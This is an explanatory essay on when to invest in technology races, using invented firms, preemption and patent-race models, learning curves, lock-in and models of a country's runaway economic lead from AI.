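# When to move in a technology race: the timing and sequencing of investment

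## What it means to time a move in a technology race

A technology race is a contest in which companies or states try to reach a technical capability before their rivals, or to stay ahead once they have it. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon, and the United States and China are now racing in artificial intelligence (AI). Each competitor has limited money, so it must keep deciding whether to spend more on being ahead now or on being able to get ahead later. A carmaker with a million to spend, for example, may have to choose between putting it into this year's model and putting it into a battery plant that opens in three years.

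### Standing, position and lead

An actor's *standing* is how good its technology is today compared with its rivals'. Its *position* is the assets that will determine its standing later, such as factories, chips, energy, skills and users. A firm can have excellent standing but a poor position, for example if it makes the best product on the market in a plant that is nearly worn out.

A firm's position in a technology race changes slowly. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) compares a firm's know-how to the water in a bathtub. This year's research spending flows in through the tap, and some of the water leaks away as old knowledge goes out of date. A manager can raise spending immediately, but know-how takes time to build up.

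An asset's *lead time* is the delay between deciding to build it and being able to use it. Extra money shortens lead times only up to a point. Dierickx and Cool argue that steady research spending over a given period adds more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half as long, and give the example of a business student trying to learn two years' material in one. So an actor that realizes late that it needs an asset will pay more for it, or get less. A firm can buy machines, but it has to build up its customers' trust and its own research skill, and those are the assets that a well-funded rival finds hardest to match.

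A *lead* is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level, usually given in months or years. People also measure leads in resources, such as twice the budget or ten times the chips. A lead in resources does not reliably indicate a lead in time, because a small gap in resources can take years to close, and a follower with far fewer resources can be only months behind.

### Two rivals with equal budgets

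Alder and Birch are invented companies that each have 10 units of money to spend every year. A unit spent on today's product yields one unit of output that year and nothing afterwards. A unit spent on capacity yields nothing for three years and 0.4 units of output every year after that, with no running costs. Alder spends all its money on the product, and Birch spends all of its money on capacity.

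| Year | Alder's output | Birch's output | Alder's total to date | Birch's total to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 50 | 12 |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | 60 | 24 |
| 7 | 10 | 16 | 70 | 40 |
| 8 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 9 | 10 | 24 | 90 | 84 |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 100 | 112 |

Birch overtakes in year 6. From year 4 its output in year *t* is 4 × (*t* − 3), which passes Alder's 10 once *t* is greater than 5.5. With equal budgets the general rule is that the builder pulls ahead when

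*t* > *L* + 1/*r*

where *L* is the lead time in years and *r* is the yearly output that one unit of capacity spending eventually yields. Here *L* is 3 and 1/*r* is 2.5. A lead time of five years would push the overtaking back to year 8. Birch's total output since the start passes Alder's only in year 10, so a judge who cares about everything produced so far would wait four years longer to declare for Birch than one who looks at current output.

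At the end of year 3, Alder is well ahead because Birch has produced nothing. But Birch has paid for capacity that will yield 12 units a year, while Alder has paid for none.

Suppose the contest ends with year 5, and the company with the higher output that year takes the whole market. Alder wins by 10 to 8, with three years of Birch's money still tied up in construction. If the contest ends a year later and both companies act exactly as before, Birch wins by 12 to 10.

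Usually nobody knows when the race will end. Alder wins if it ends within five years, and Birch wins if it lasts longer. Suppose each year has the same chance of being the last. If that chance is 10%, Birch wins about 59% of the time. If it is 20%, Alder wins about 67% of the time. The odds are even at roughly 13%. Much of Birch's risk comes from not knowing when the race will end, rather than from building itself. If Birch knew that year 5 would be the last, it could put that year's money into the product and win by 18 to 10.

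The same table shows that a lead can be small in resources but long in time. In year 6 Birch is ahead by only 2 units of output, which Alder could add by spending 5 units of money on capacity, half of one year's budget. But if Alder places the order in year 7, the new capacity doesn't start work until year 10, so Birch's lead amounts to four years. By the time Alder's output reaches 12, Birch's is 28.

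### Races with and without a finishing line

Whether Birch's patience makes sense depends on what kind of race it is in. In *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch divide races into definite and indefinite ones. A definite race has a clear finishing line, who leads before it matters little, and the result is permanent. A marathon is one example. They argue that colonising the Moon is another, because later arrivals would find it hard and expensive to dislodge the first settlers.

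An indefinite race has no finish line. Relative position matters throughout, and a competitor that falls behind can recover. In an old joke about relative position, two hikers meet a bear, and one stops to put on running shoes. When his friend objects that nobody can outrun a bear, he answers that he only has to outrun the friend. In the Anglo-German naval race, either country could answer the other's new ships with more of its own, and no single launch settled the contest.

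The winner of a definite race can depend on where the finish line is. If Alder and Birch are racing to produce 50 units in total, Alder finishes in year 5 and Birch in year 8. If they are racing to produce 20 units in a single year, Birch finishes in year 8 and Alder never does. With no finish line, Birch's plan looks better over longer periods, provided that Birch can survive three years with nothing to sell. That is a big condition when falling behind could put a company out of business.

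Rivals in an endless race vary their effort as the gap between them changes. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly, where the gap is how many more innovations one has made than the other. Firms invest when they are far enough ahead to make their lead durable, and also when they are behind and want to regain it. Their effort is not always greatest when they are level.

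Analysts disagree about what kind of race AI is. Prasad and Welch call it indefinite. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, an essay on US-China competition, goes further and calls "race" an especially poor metaphor, because AI has no finish line like the Moon landing in the space race. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the two countries, so either could win the race to build the best AI and still lose the wider contest. The others include races to use AI in national security, to use it in the economy, and to supply the technology the rest of the world uses. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both sides should want to avoid.

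An open-ended contest might still end in one of two ways. The first is feedback, in which an early lead widens by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines when this could happen, which would mean the contest had an end point that nobody saw in advance. The second is an outside event. Prasad and Welch worry that if China drew level with the United States in AI and expected to fall back again, its leaders might feel they had to act over Taiwan now or never. A brief loss of standing would then matter a great deal, even if the loser could otherwise have recovered.

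### Investment that cannot be undone

Birch also cannot get its money back. An investment is *irreversible* when the investor cannot recover what it spent by selling the asset or using it for something else. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant, which can only make steel. If demand for steel falls, the owner can try to sell the plant, but the only buyers are other steel companies facing the same fall in demand, so the money is a sunk cost.

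Many investments are partly irreversible. Any industry can use trucks and computers, yet even new ones resell for well below their purchase price. The cost of hiring and training staff is also hard to recover.

Irreversibility matters most when a firm could wait to invest. Waiting lets it learn about prices, costs and demand before it commits, and investing today gives up that chance. Pindyck allows for exceptions, such as a firm that must invest earlier than it otherwise would to preempt a competitor.

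Suppose a new design makes Birch's kind of plant worthless at the start of year 4. Birch has lost 30 units of money and has no output to show for them. Alder bought its output one year at a time and can buy something else. But a plant that its owner cannot easily abandon is a more believable warning to rivals than a plan to expand. Dierickx and Cool likewise argue that capacity can deter a newcomer but this year's output level cannot, because it is so easily changed.

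Irreversibility also makes it hard to tell from outside who is doing well. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, points out that a large AI system in daily use can mean either that a firm is ahead of its competitors or that it committed too early to a design that cannot absorb later improvements.

### How the choice looks in AI

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical values learned from data, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. *Training* adjusts these values to fit patterns in huge amounts of text, images or other material. *Running* the model, or inference, means using the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. *Frontier models* are the most capable ones available at a given time.

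Training and running AI models both require *compute*, the processing power of specialised chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many calculations at once. They are made in fabrication plants, or fabs, which take years to build, and are installed by the thousand in data centres. Analysts often measure compute by the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

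A chip serving customers is not available for research, so an AI company faces the choice between Alder's plan and Birch's every day. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development in 2025. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training of released models. The rest went on experiments, generating data and other research. A competitor that learns which experiments worked may be able to skip many of them.

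This is one reason a country's standing, measured in months, can look so different from its position, measured in chips. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, by Epoch AI's count, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States roughly ten times China's compute. (The shares in its chart, 77% and 12%, imply a little over six times, but the gap is large either way.) The commentary compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product as good as anybody's, but it can't make many products or sell them in volume. A country with less compute can likewise concentrate it on one strong model, and then struggle to run that model for millions of users. Followers can also copy published methods or train on a stronger model's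 outputs (distillation), though such savings probably don't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Even the figure in months needs care, because Epoch AI counts how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now, whereas a lead is the time the follower will take to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. In Gan's scenario, a follower starts six months behind and gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If both sides halt their research for two years while their stocks of chips keep growing, the gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that then broke the truce would close it in 5.7 months. These numbers rest on assumed inputs and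 are not a forecast, but they show that a government learns rather little from "six months behind" unless it also knows how the follower is making progress and what resources it has.

### Five answers

One strategy in a technology race is to move first, because a rival that gets there earlier may take a prize that nobody can win back. Another is to wait and follow, because a follower can learn from the pioneer's mistakes at a fraction of the cost. A third is to build capacity before it is needed, because chip factories, power supplies and a skilled workforce take years to create, which is too long to wait once a crisis begins. A fourth is to slow the rival, for instance through export controls (legal limits on selling technology abroad), because this also widens a lead. A fifth is to use part of a lead for safety, because an actor that is some months ahead can take time to make its technology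 less dangerous and still arrive first.

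## The case for moving first: the threat of being preempted

A company that could adopt a new technology today usually gains something by waiting, because equipment gets cheaper and engineers learn to install it with less disruption. With no rivals, it would wait until the saving from another month's delay no longer exceeded the profit lost. But a rival can move first and take customers, sites or patents that the company can't win back. *Preemption* means acting earlier than one otherwise would because a rival might act first.

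*Networks, Options and Preemption* (Mason and Weeds, 2000) gives the example of web addresses. Early arrivals could cheaply get the names they wanted, but business.com sold for $150,000 in 1997.

The threat of being preempted makes the first firm move earlier. Economists have used models of two identical firms to show that how much earlier depends largely on what each firm can see of the other.

### Firms that fix their dates in advance

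In the model of Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, two firms hear of a new machine that cuts production costs. Both know exactly what it will do for their profits. The cost of installing it falls over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, sets out the assumptions about yearly profit, which depends on who has the machine:

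- πL if the firm is the only one to have it
- π₂ if both firms have it
- π₀ if neither has it
- πF if only the rival has it

These run from largest to smallest. Going first also adds more to a firm's profit than going second, so πL − π₀ is larger than π₂ − πF.

Each firm picks its adoption date at the outset and sticks to it. Although the firms are identical, they pick different dates, and the earlier one earns more. The later firm has less to gain from the machine, so it waits for a lower price. Reinganum (1981), in *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology*, finds the same pattern with any number of firms. A technology can therefore spread slowly through an industry even when all firms are equally able and informed.

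The later firm gains little by jumping ahead if its rival's date is fixed. Suppose Birch has committed to buying the machine in year 5. If Alder buys in year 4, Birch still buys a year later, so Alder has the market to itself for only one year. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, points out that a firm free to change its plans would react differently. After seeing Alder buy first, Birch would put off its own purchase until the price had fallen further, and Alder would have a much longer monopoly.

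Few firms can bind themselves like this. But as Smirnov and Wait (2013) note in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, the model also fits firms that cannot see each other's moves, since a firm can't respond to a move it doesn't know about.

### Firms that can watch and react

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) changes only that assumption. In its model, firms can see and respond to a rival's move immediately, and they cannot commit to an adoption date in advance.

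The way to solve the model is to start from the end. Once one firm has moved, the other has nobody left to race and simply picks its own best date, *T*. Everything else then depends on *t*, the date of the first move. The firm that moves first gets the leader's payoff, L(*t*), and the other gets the follower's payoff, F(*t*):

L(*t*) = [π₀(1 − e^(−δ*t*)) + πL(e^(−δ*t*) − e^(−δ*T*)) + π₂e^(−δ*T*)]/δ − C(*t*)

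F(*t*) = [π₀(1 − e^(−δ*t*)) + πF(e^(−δ*t*) − e^(−δ*T*)) + π₂e^(−δ*T*)]/δ − C(*T*)

Here δ is the interest rate and C is the cost of adopting at a given date, in today's money. The terms in square brackets cover the years before anyone has the machine, the years when only the leader has it, and the years when both do. Most of this cancels when one subtracts F from L:

L(*t*) − F(*t*) = (πL − πF)(e^(−δ*t*) − e^(−δ*T*))/δ − [C(*t*) − C(*T*)]

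The advantage of leading is the extra profit earned during the head start minus the extra cost of buying early. At first the machine is so expensive that following is better, but leading becomes better as the price falls.

These invented payoffs for Alder and Birch have that shape:

| Year of the first move | Leader earns (L) | Follower earns (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
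| 4 | 11 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 9 |
| 6 | 11 | 9.5 |

A firm with no rival would move in year 5 and earn 12. If Alder plans to do so, Birch can follow and earn 9, or move a day before Alder and earn almost 12. Alder can anticipate this, so it does better to move a day before Birch. The same reasoning applies at every date when L is above F, so the first move comes in year 3. The leader and the follower would then each earn 8, and neither firm has a reason to move earlier. In year 2, for instance, the leader would earn 6 and the follower 7.5.

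So one firm moves in year 3, with each equally likely to be first, and the other waits until after year 6. Both earn 8. Fudenberg and Tirole call this *rent equalization*, where rents are the gains from adopting the technology at a good time. The firm that moves in year 3 would much rather wait, since L is rising steeply. It moves only because its rival would move first if it waited.

If the dates had been fixed in advance, the leader would have earned 12 and the follower 9. Preemption leaves both firms with less than the follower would have earned, and their combined earnings drop from 21 to 16. Hoppe makes the general point that each firm may wish one of them could credibly promise not to jump ahead.

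The damage isn't always so large. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) plots a two-firm example in which a lone adopter earns 440 a year and two adopters earn 300 each, with an interest rate of 10%. Solving this example with the paper's cost curve gives a best adoption date for the leader of about 11.4 years without the threat of preemption, and about 10.1 years with it. The earlier move reduces the leader's payoff from 611 to 577, or by roughly 6%. The follower gets 577 in both cases.

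The undercutting also depends on firms being able to act at short intervals. If Alder and Birch could act only once a year, one of them could safely move in year 4 and earn 11. The other firm would earn 8 by moving in year 3 and 8.5 by following, so it would follow. Steg shows that as the gaps between decisions shrink towards zero, the outcome in which both firms use the same strategy approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's. A firm facing a slow-moving rival can wait longer than their result implies.

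Evidence that real firms behave this way is thin. Hoppe cites Genesove's study of American daily newspapers deciding between 1964 and 1967 whether to buy offset presses. Where one of a town's two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy. That fits preemption, since the survivor no longer had a rival to beat, but a town that has just lost a newspaper may also be a poor place to invest. Karshenas and Stoneman studied computer-controlled machine tools in Britain and found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption affected its timing.

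### When the rush to be first breaks down

If a follower would respond quickly, going first gives only a brief head start. Suppose Alder and Birch would each earn 13 by adopting together in year 10. Neither could earn more than 12 by moving earlier alone, so neither has a reason to do so. Fudenberg and Tirole show that late joint adoption can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. According to Steg, this requires the best payoff from moving together to be at least as high as the best payoff from leading earlier. The rush to year 3 is still an equilibrium too, so each firm has to expect the other to wait. Fudenberg and Tirole think they would, because both do better by waiting.

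Equal payoffs are not guaranteed with three or more firms. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that payoffs are equal for any number of firms if a firm that has not yet invested earns the same no matter how many rivals have. Even then, the investment dates can be quite different from those in the two-firm case.

With three firms there is also a race for second place. If being second is far better than being third, that race starts early, and a firm that wants the market to itself for a while has to invest even earlier and pay even more. Often this isn't worth it, and the first two firms invest on the same day. In one example, a firm earns 440 a year alone, 300 with one rival and 150 with two, and the first two investments coincide. If it earns 240 with one rival instead, they come at different dates. Two firms that invest together may therefore both be trying to avoid coming third, even if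 one appears to be copying the other.

A firm may also be unsure whether its rival can go first. *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992) adds a small chance that a firm is an imitator, which can copy a technology but cannot pioneer it. Firms still see each other's moves immediately, but each knows only its own type.

Suppose now that year 3 passes and nobody moves. Alder becomes more confident that Birch is an imitator, and so less afraid of waiting. But that gives a capable Birch a reason to sit still and look like an imitator. In equilibrium, capable firms all hold off for a while. After that they move at random times, and by the leader's best date a capable firm is certain to have moved unless its rival has gone first. If L and F rise in straight lines, the period in which nobody moves lasts

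*D* × *q*^((*a* − *b*)/*a*)

where *D* is the time between the date when L equals F and the date when L peaks, *q* is the chance that the rival is an imitator, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rises in L and F.

In the table, *D* is two years, and straight lines from year 3 to year 5 give an *a* of 2 and a *b* of 0.5. If *q* is 10%, the quiet period lasts a little over four months and a capable firm expects to earn 8.7 instead of 8. If *q* is 50%, the period lasts about 14 months and the firm expects to earn 10.4. Hendricks is right that even a tiny doubt preserves some of the gains from waiting, but with these numbers only a large doubt preserves most of them. A small doubt preserves more when F rises almost as fast as L.

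People in experiments are more patient than the theory of preemption predicts. Hendricks cites work by McKelvey and Palfrey on the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game with the larger share of a growing pot or to let it continue. In theory, the first player ends the game immediately, but that happened in only 37 of 662 games. The results fitted very well with a model in which players thought there was a small chance of facing an altruist.

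These models all assume that firms know what the technology is worth. Uncertainty about its worth usually makes delay more valuable, which is the basis of the case for waiting. But Mason and Weeds find that a little uncertainty can make the leader move earlier if the technology is worth much more when others use it too.

### When a tiny head start is enough

Alder and Birch were buying a finished machine, but firms in a patent race have to invent something, and the winner takes the whole prize. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues ask when a firm that starts slightly late should compete.

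In the basic model, research costs a fixed amount per month, and a firm's chance of making the discovery in any month rises with the time it has already spent on research. A firm therefore loses money on average each month until it has enough experience for its expected winnings to cover its costs. The prize is big enough to cover one firm's research costs, but not those of two firms that both continue until one succeeds. Each firm can always see how experienced the other is, and neither can speed up its research.

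Under these conditions, a firm with any head start, even a single day, wins the race, and the follower never begins. This is surprising because discovery is partly luck, and a firm one day behind would have almost the same chance of success as the leader.

If both firms stayed in the race, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile whatever its rival did. The follower, still just short of that level, would then face a rival that would never quit, and it would have to give up after paying for all its research up to then. Since both firms know this from the start, the follower can't scare the leader off by threatening to fight, and it does better to save its money.

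A day's lead is worth far more in a patent race than in Fudenberg and Tirole's adoption model. Alder and Birch lost the advantage of leading by competing for it, whereas in a patent race a firm that starts a day behind drops out and leaves the leader without a rival. But if the prize is large enough to cover both firms' research, the follower stays in however far behind it is.

The follower may also stay in if it has some chance of *leapfrogging*, or moving ahead of the leader in progress towards the discovery. It must have some chance of becoming the favourite, even if it is likely to win by luck from behind.

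A follower can leapfrog the leader by making an intermediate breakthrough first. Fudenberg and colleagues model research as two stages, an initial idea and a patentable design, and assume that everyone knows as soon as a firm has the idea. A less experienced firm might get the idea first by luck, and the former leader might then quit. Depending on costs and the size of the prize, the follower may drop out immediately, stay until a certain date and then give up, or keep going unless the leader completes the first stage early enough.

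Another way is to catch up before the leader notices. In a further version of the model, the firms must complete a fixed number of steps, and each firm sees its rival's move in a period only after that period ends. A firm can take one step per period, or sprint and take two, but sprinting costs more than twice as much. If both finish in the same period, the one with more total progress wins, and a coin toss decides the winner if they are equal.

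Suppose the prize is 20, a single step costs 1 and a two-step sprint costs 3. This is what the model gives when the leader has three steps left:

| Follower's gap | Leader | Follower | Leader expects | Follower expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sprints | Sprints | 4 | 4 |
| One step | Sprints 57% of the time | Quits 89% of the time, otherwise sprints | 15.8 | 0 |
| Two steps or more | Takes single steps | Quits | 17 | 0 |

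When the gap is one step, both firms have to be unpredictable. If the leader always took single steps, the follower would sprint and draw level. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit, and the leader would be paying for speed it didn't need.

Most of the value of leading comes from the first step. Moving from level to one step ahead raises a firm's expected earnings from 4 to 15.8, and a further step adds only 1.2. Firms that start level therefore tend to spend heavily at first, after which one drops out and the other slows down. A bigger prize makes level firms start spending heavily when they are further from the finish, but it doesn't bring a firm that is two steps behind back into the race.

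If the firms learn about each other's progress more quickly, the follower has less time to catch up unseen, so it gives up at a smaller gap. As the delay in learning approaches zero, any lead is enough to make the follower give up. Better information about a rival can have opposite effects on the pace of a race. When two evenly matched firms are waiting to adopt a machine, they rush because each can see and respond to the other's move, while a firm that can see it is ahead in a patent race can slow down.

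Secrecy can also slow a race between firms that don't know each other's progress. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games*, find that secrecy makes firms less afraid of preemption, so they take longer to disclose their discoveries. When results are likely to leak, firms are more eager to patent immediately, even if their discoveries are less valuable.

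## The case that early leads compound

In a patent race, a firm that starts a day ahead can win because its rival gives up. A lead can also grow while both firms keep competing, if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. Experience may lower the leader's costs, its users may attract more users, and its profits may pay for more capacity. A lead *compounds* when effects like these make it grow as a ratio, for example from twice the rival's output to four times.

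### Costs that fall with experience

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that an aeroplane gets cheaper to build as the plant builds more of them. Wright's law is usually written

cost of unit *N* = cost of the first unit × *N*^(−*b*)

Each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found an average rate of 20% for seven generations of memory chips sold between 1974 and 1992. When production of a chip begins, as much as 90% of output can be faulty, and experience can bring that below 10%.

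Suppose Alder has made 8,000 chips and Birch has made 1,000. If unit cost falls 20% each time a firm's total output doubles, Alder is three doublings ahead and its unit cost is 51% of Birch's. But if each then makes 1,000 chips a year, their totals after ten years are 18,000 and 11,000, and Alder's cost has risen to 85% of Birch's. The learning curve alone therefore shrinks Alder's cost advantage, which grows only if Alder uses its lower costs to win enough customers to outsell Birch by more than eight to one. Firms therefore have a reason to charge very little at first, since every sale today makes later chips cheaper to produce.

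*The Learning Curve and Competition* (Spence, 1981) models how an industry develops when each firm's costs depend on its accumulated output, and how this changes when firms also learn from one another. Irwin and Klenow found that memory chip makers did learn from one another, though a firm learned three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. If each firm learns a third as much from a rival's chip as from its own, Alder's initial cost is 77% of Birch's instead of 51%. Learning spread between countries as easily as within them. Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next; the effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven generations. A follower could therefore start almost level with the leader in each new generation.

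It is also hard to tell how much of the fall in costs comes from experience, because cheaper products sell more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoid this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War, when orders depended mainly on military needs. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the passage of time. Followers can probably benefit from the reductions that come with time without having produced much themselves.

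### Adoption that attracts adoption

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how chance can then determine which of two technologies takes over the market. An earlier version of the model is in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983).

Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half of them are of type R and naturally prefer A, while the other half are of type S and prefer B. What a buyer gets also depends on the numbers who have already chosen each technology, *n*A and *n*B:

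| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | aR + r × *n*A | bR + r × *n*B |
| Type S | aS + s × *n*A | bS + s × *n*B |

When r and s are positive, every adoption makes a technology more attractive. Type S buyers give up their natural preference for B once

*n*A − *n*B > (bS − aS)/s

From then on everybody chooses A, and its lead can only grow. Arthur calls this *lock-in*. A similar threshold applies to B.

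Suppose buyers choose between technologies A and B. Each buyer values the one it naturally prefers at 17 and the other at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value. A lead of more than 3.5 adopters outweighs the 7-point preference, so the first technology to get four buyers ahead wins everyone who comes later. Until then, each new buyer is equally likely to prefer either technology, and the lead moves up or down by one at random. From a level start, each technology has a 50% chance of winning, and lock-in takes 16 buyers on average. If A starts just two buyers ahead, its chance rises to 75%, even in a market that will eventually have millions of buyers.

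The worse technology can win. Suppose all buyers are alike, A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 8 plus 2 for each earlier adopter. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. The eleventh buyer gets 20, but would have got 28 if everyone had chosen B. Arthur suggests that something like this happened with cars. Petrol cars in North America seem to have gained a decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Steam might have done as well or better with equal development, although Arthur is cautious about the engineering evidence.

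Nobody owns either technology in this model, so nobody can cut prices to win the first few buyers. A company that owned one would have good reason to do so. Arthur notes that after lock-in, subsidizing the losing technology achieves nothing unless the subsidy is large, in which case it can drive out the winner. But lock-in is not certain if the benefits of further adoption run out. Two technologies can also both survive when buyers have different needs. For example, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton.

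### Growing faster than the rest of the world

A leader that reinvests its profits widens its proportional lead only if it grows at a higher rate than its rival. If Alder has twice Birch's capital, and both earn 10% a year and reinvest all of it, Alder stays twice as big.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, argues that a country's early lead could compound after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work humans can. The result could be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other strengths "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In Davidson's scenario, the country gains this advantage by growing until it makes up nearly all of the world economy, rather than by the military means people usually imagine.

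Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and robots it could, and those workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(*t*) = Y₀/(1 − *k*Y₀*t*)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1 and *k* is 0.01, they initially grow at 2% and 1% a year. The larger is three times as big after 25 years, six times after 40 and 11 times after 45. Its output becomes infinite in year 50, so the equation can only describe a phase of growth that ends when technology reaches its limits. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

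Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade with each other and outgrow it. So to pull away, a country or a bloc of allies would need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks that is plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. A bloc that stopped trading with other countries would lose output at first, because no country makes everything it needs, but that might not matter much if the bloc's economy were doubling every year.

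Davidson finds *diffusion*, the spread of technology to others, a much stronger objection. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time. Davidson thinks this announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Technology could also spread because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If American AI systems taught German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, those robots would be in Germany, and so would the next generation that they built. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion.

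### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Sytsma tries to work out when diffusion lets followers catch up and when the leader pulls away. RAND's term *decisive economic advantage* means an early lead that feedback widens until nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes economic capacity, and a country with that advantage might never use it to dominate others.

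The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, is how much better the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more the leader uses AI in its economy, and the hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity it has for running AI. All three are natural logarithms of ratios. A gap of 0 means that the blocs are level, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. With Δx′ standing for the yearly change in Δx, and likewise for the others, the equations are

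Δx′ = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

Δz′ = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δh′ = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

Here Δy is the income gap. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes through copying (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
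| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes as the follower adopts AI and the leader's market fills up | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
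| μ | How much an income lead adds to the hardware lead | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A λ of −0.14, for instance, means that a gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. The min and max terms apply when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run. Only the AI that runs produces useful experience, and the hardware shortage slows further deployment.

A bloc's deployment is z = ln(1 + η*a*), where *a* is the amount of AI labour per human worker and η is its productivity compared with human labour, from 1 to 16 in the simulations. Income then follows from

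Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital per worker and α is capital's share of income, set at 0.3. If investment responds quickly, the capital gap matches the gap in productivity and the equation becomes Δy = Δx + Δz. If it responds slowly, the capital gap moves towards the income gap at 7% to 12% a year. When hardware is scarce, Δh takes the place of Δz in the income equation.

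### When the gap runs away

Once the head start has faded, φ, ξ and ψ are zero and only the feedback remains. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, and the gap grows by itself. This is often called an *intelligence explosion*. But the gap can also grow when λx is negative.

Take the case of ample hardware first. A technology gap of Δx widens deployment by ρΔx a year, while the deployment gap shrinks at a rate of −λz. The two balance when Δz is ρΔx/(−λz). Experience from that extra deployment adds βρΔx/(−λz) to the technology gap each year, and copying removes −λxΔx. The lead therefore runs away if

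βρ > λxλz

Whether an early lead compounds depends on the relative strength of two effects. Better technology leads to more deployment, which in turn improves the technology, while other forces close the gap between leaders and followers.

When hardware is scarce, the leader has to buy more before it can deploy more, so the loop runs through income. With quick investment, Δy is Δx + Δh, and the hardware equation becomes Δh′ = μΔx + (λh + μ)Δh. The same reasoning gives the condition

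βμ > λx(λh + μ)

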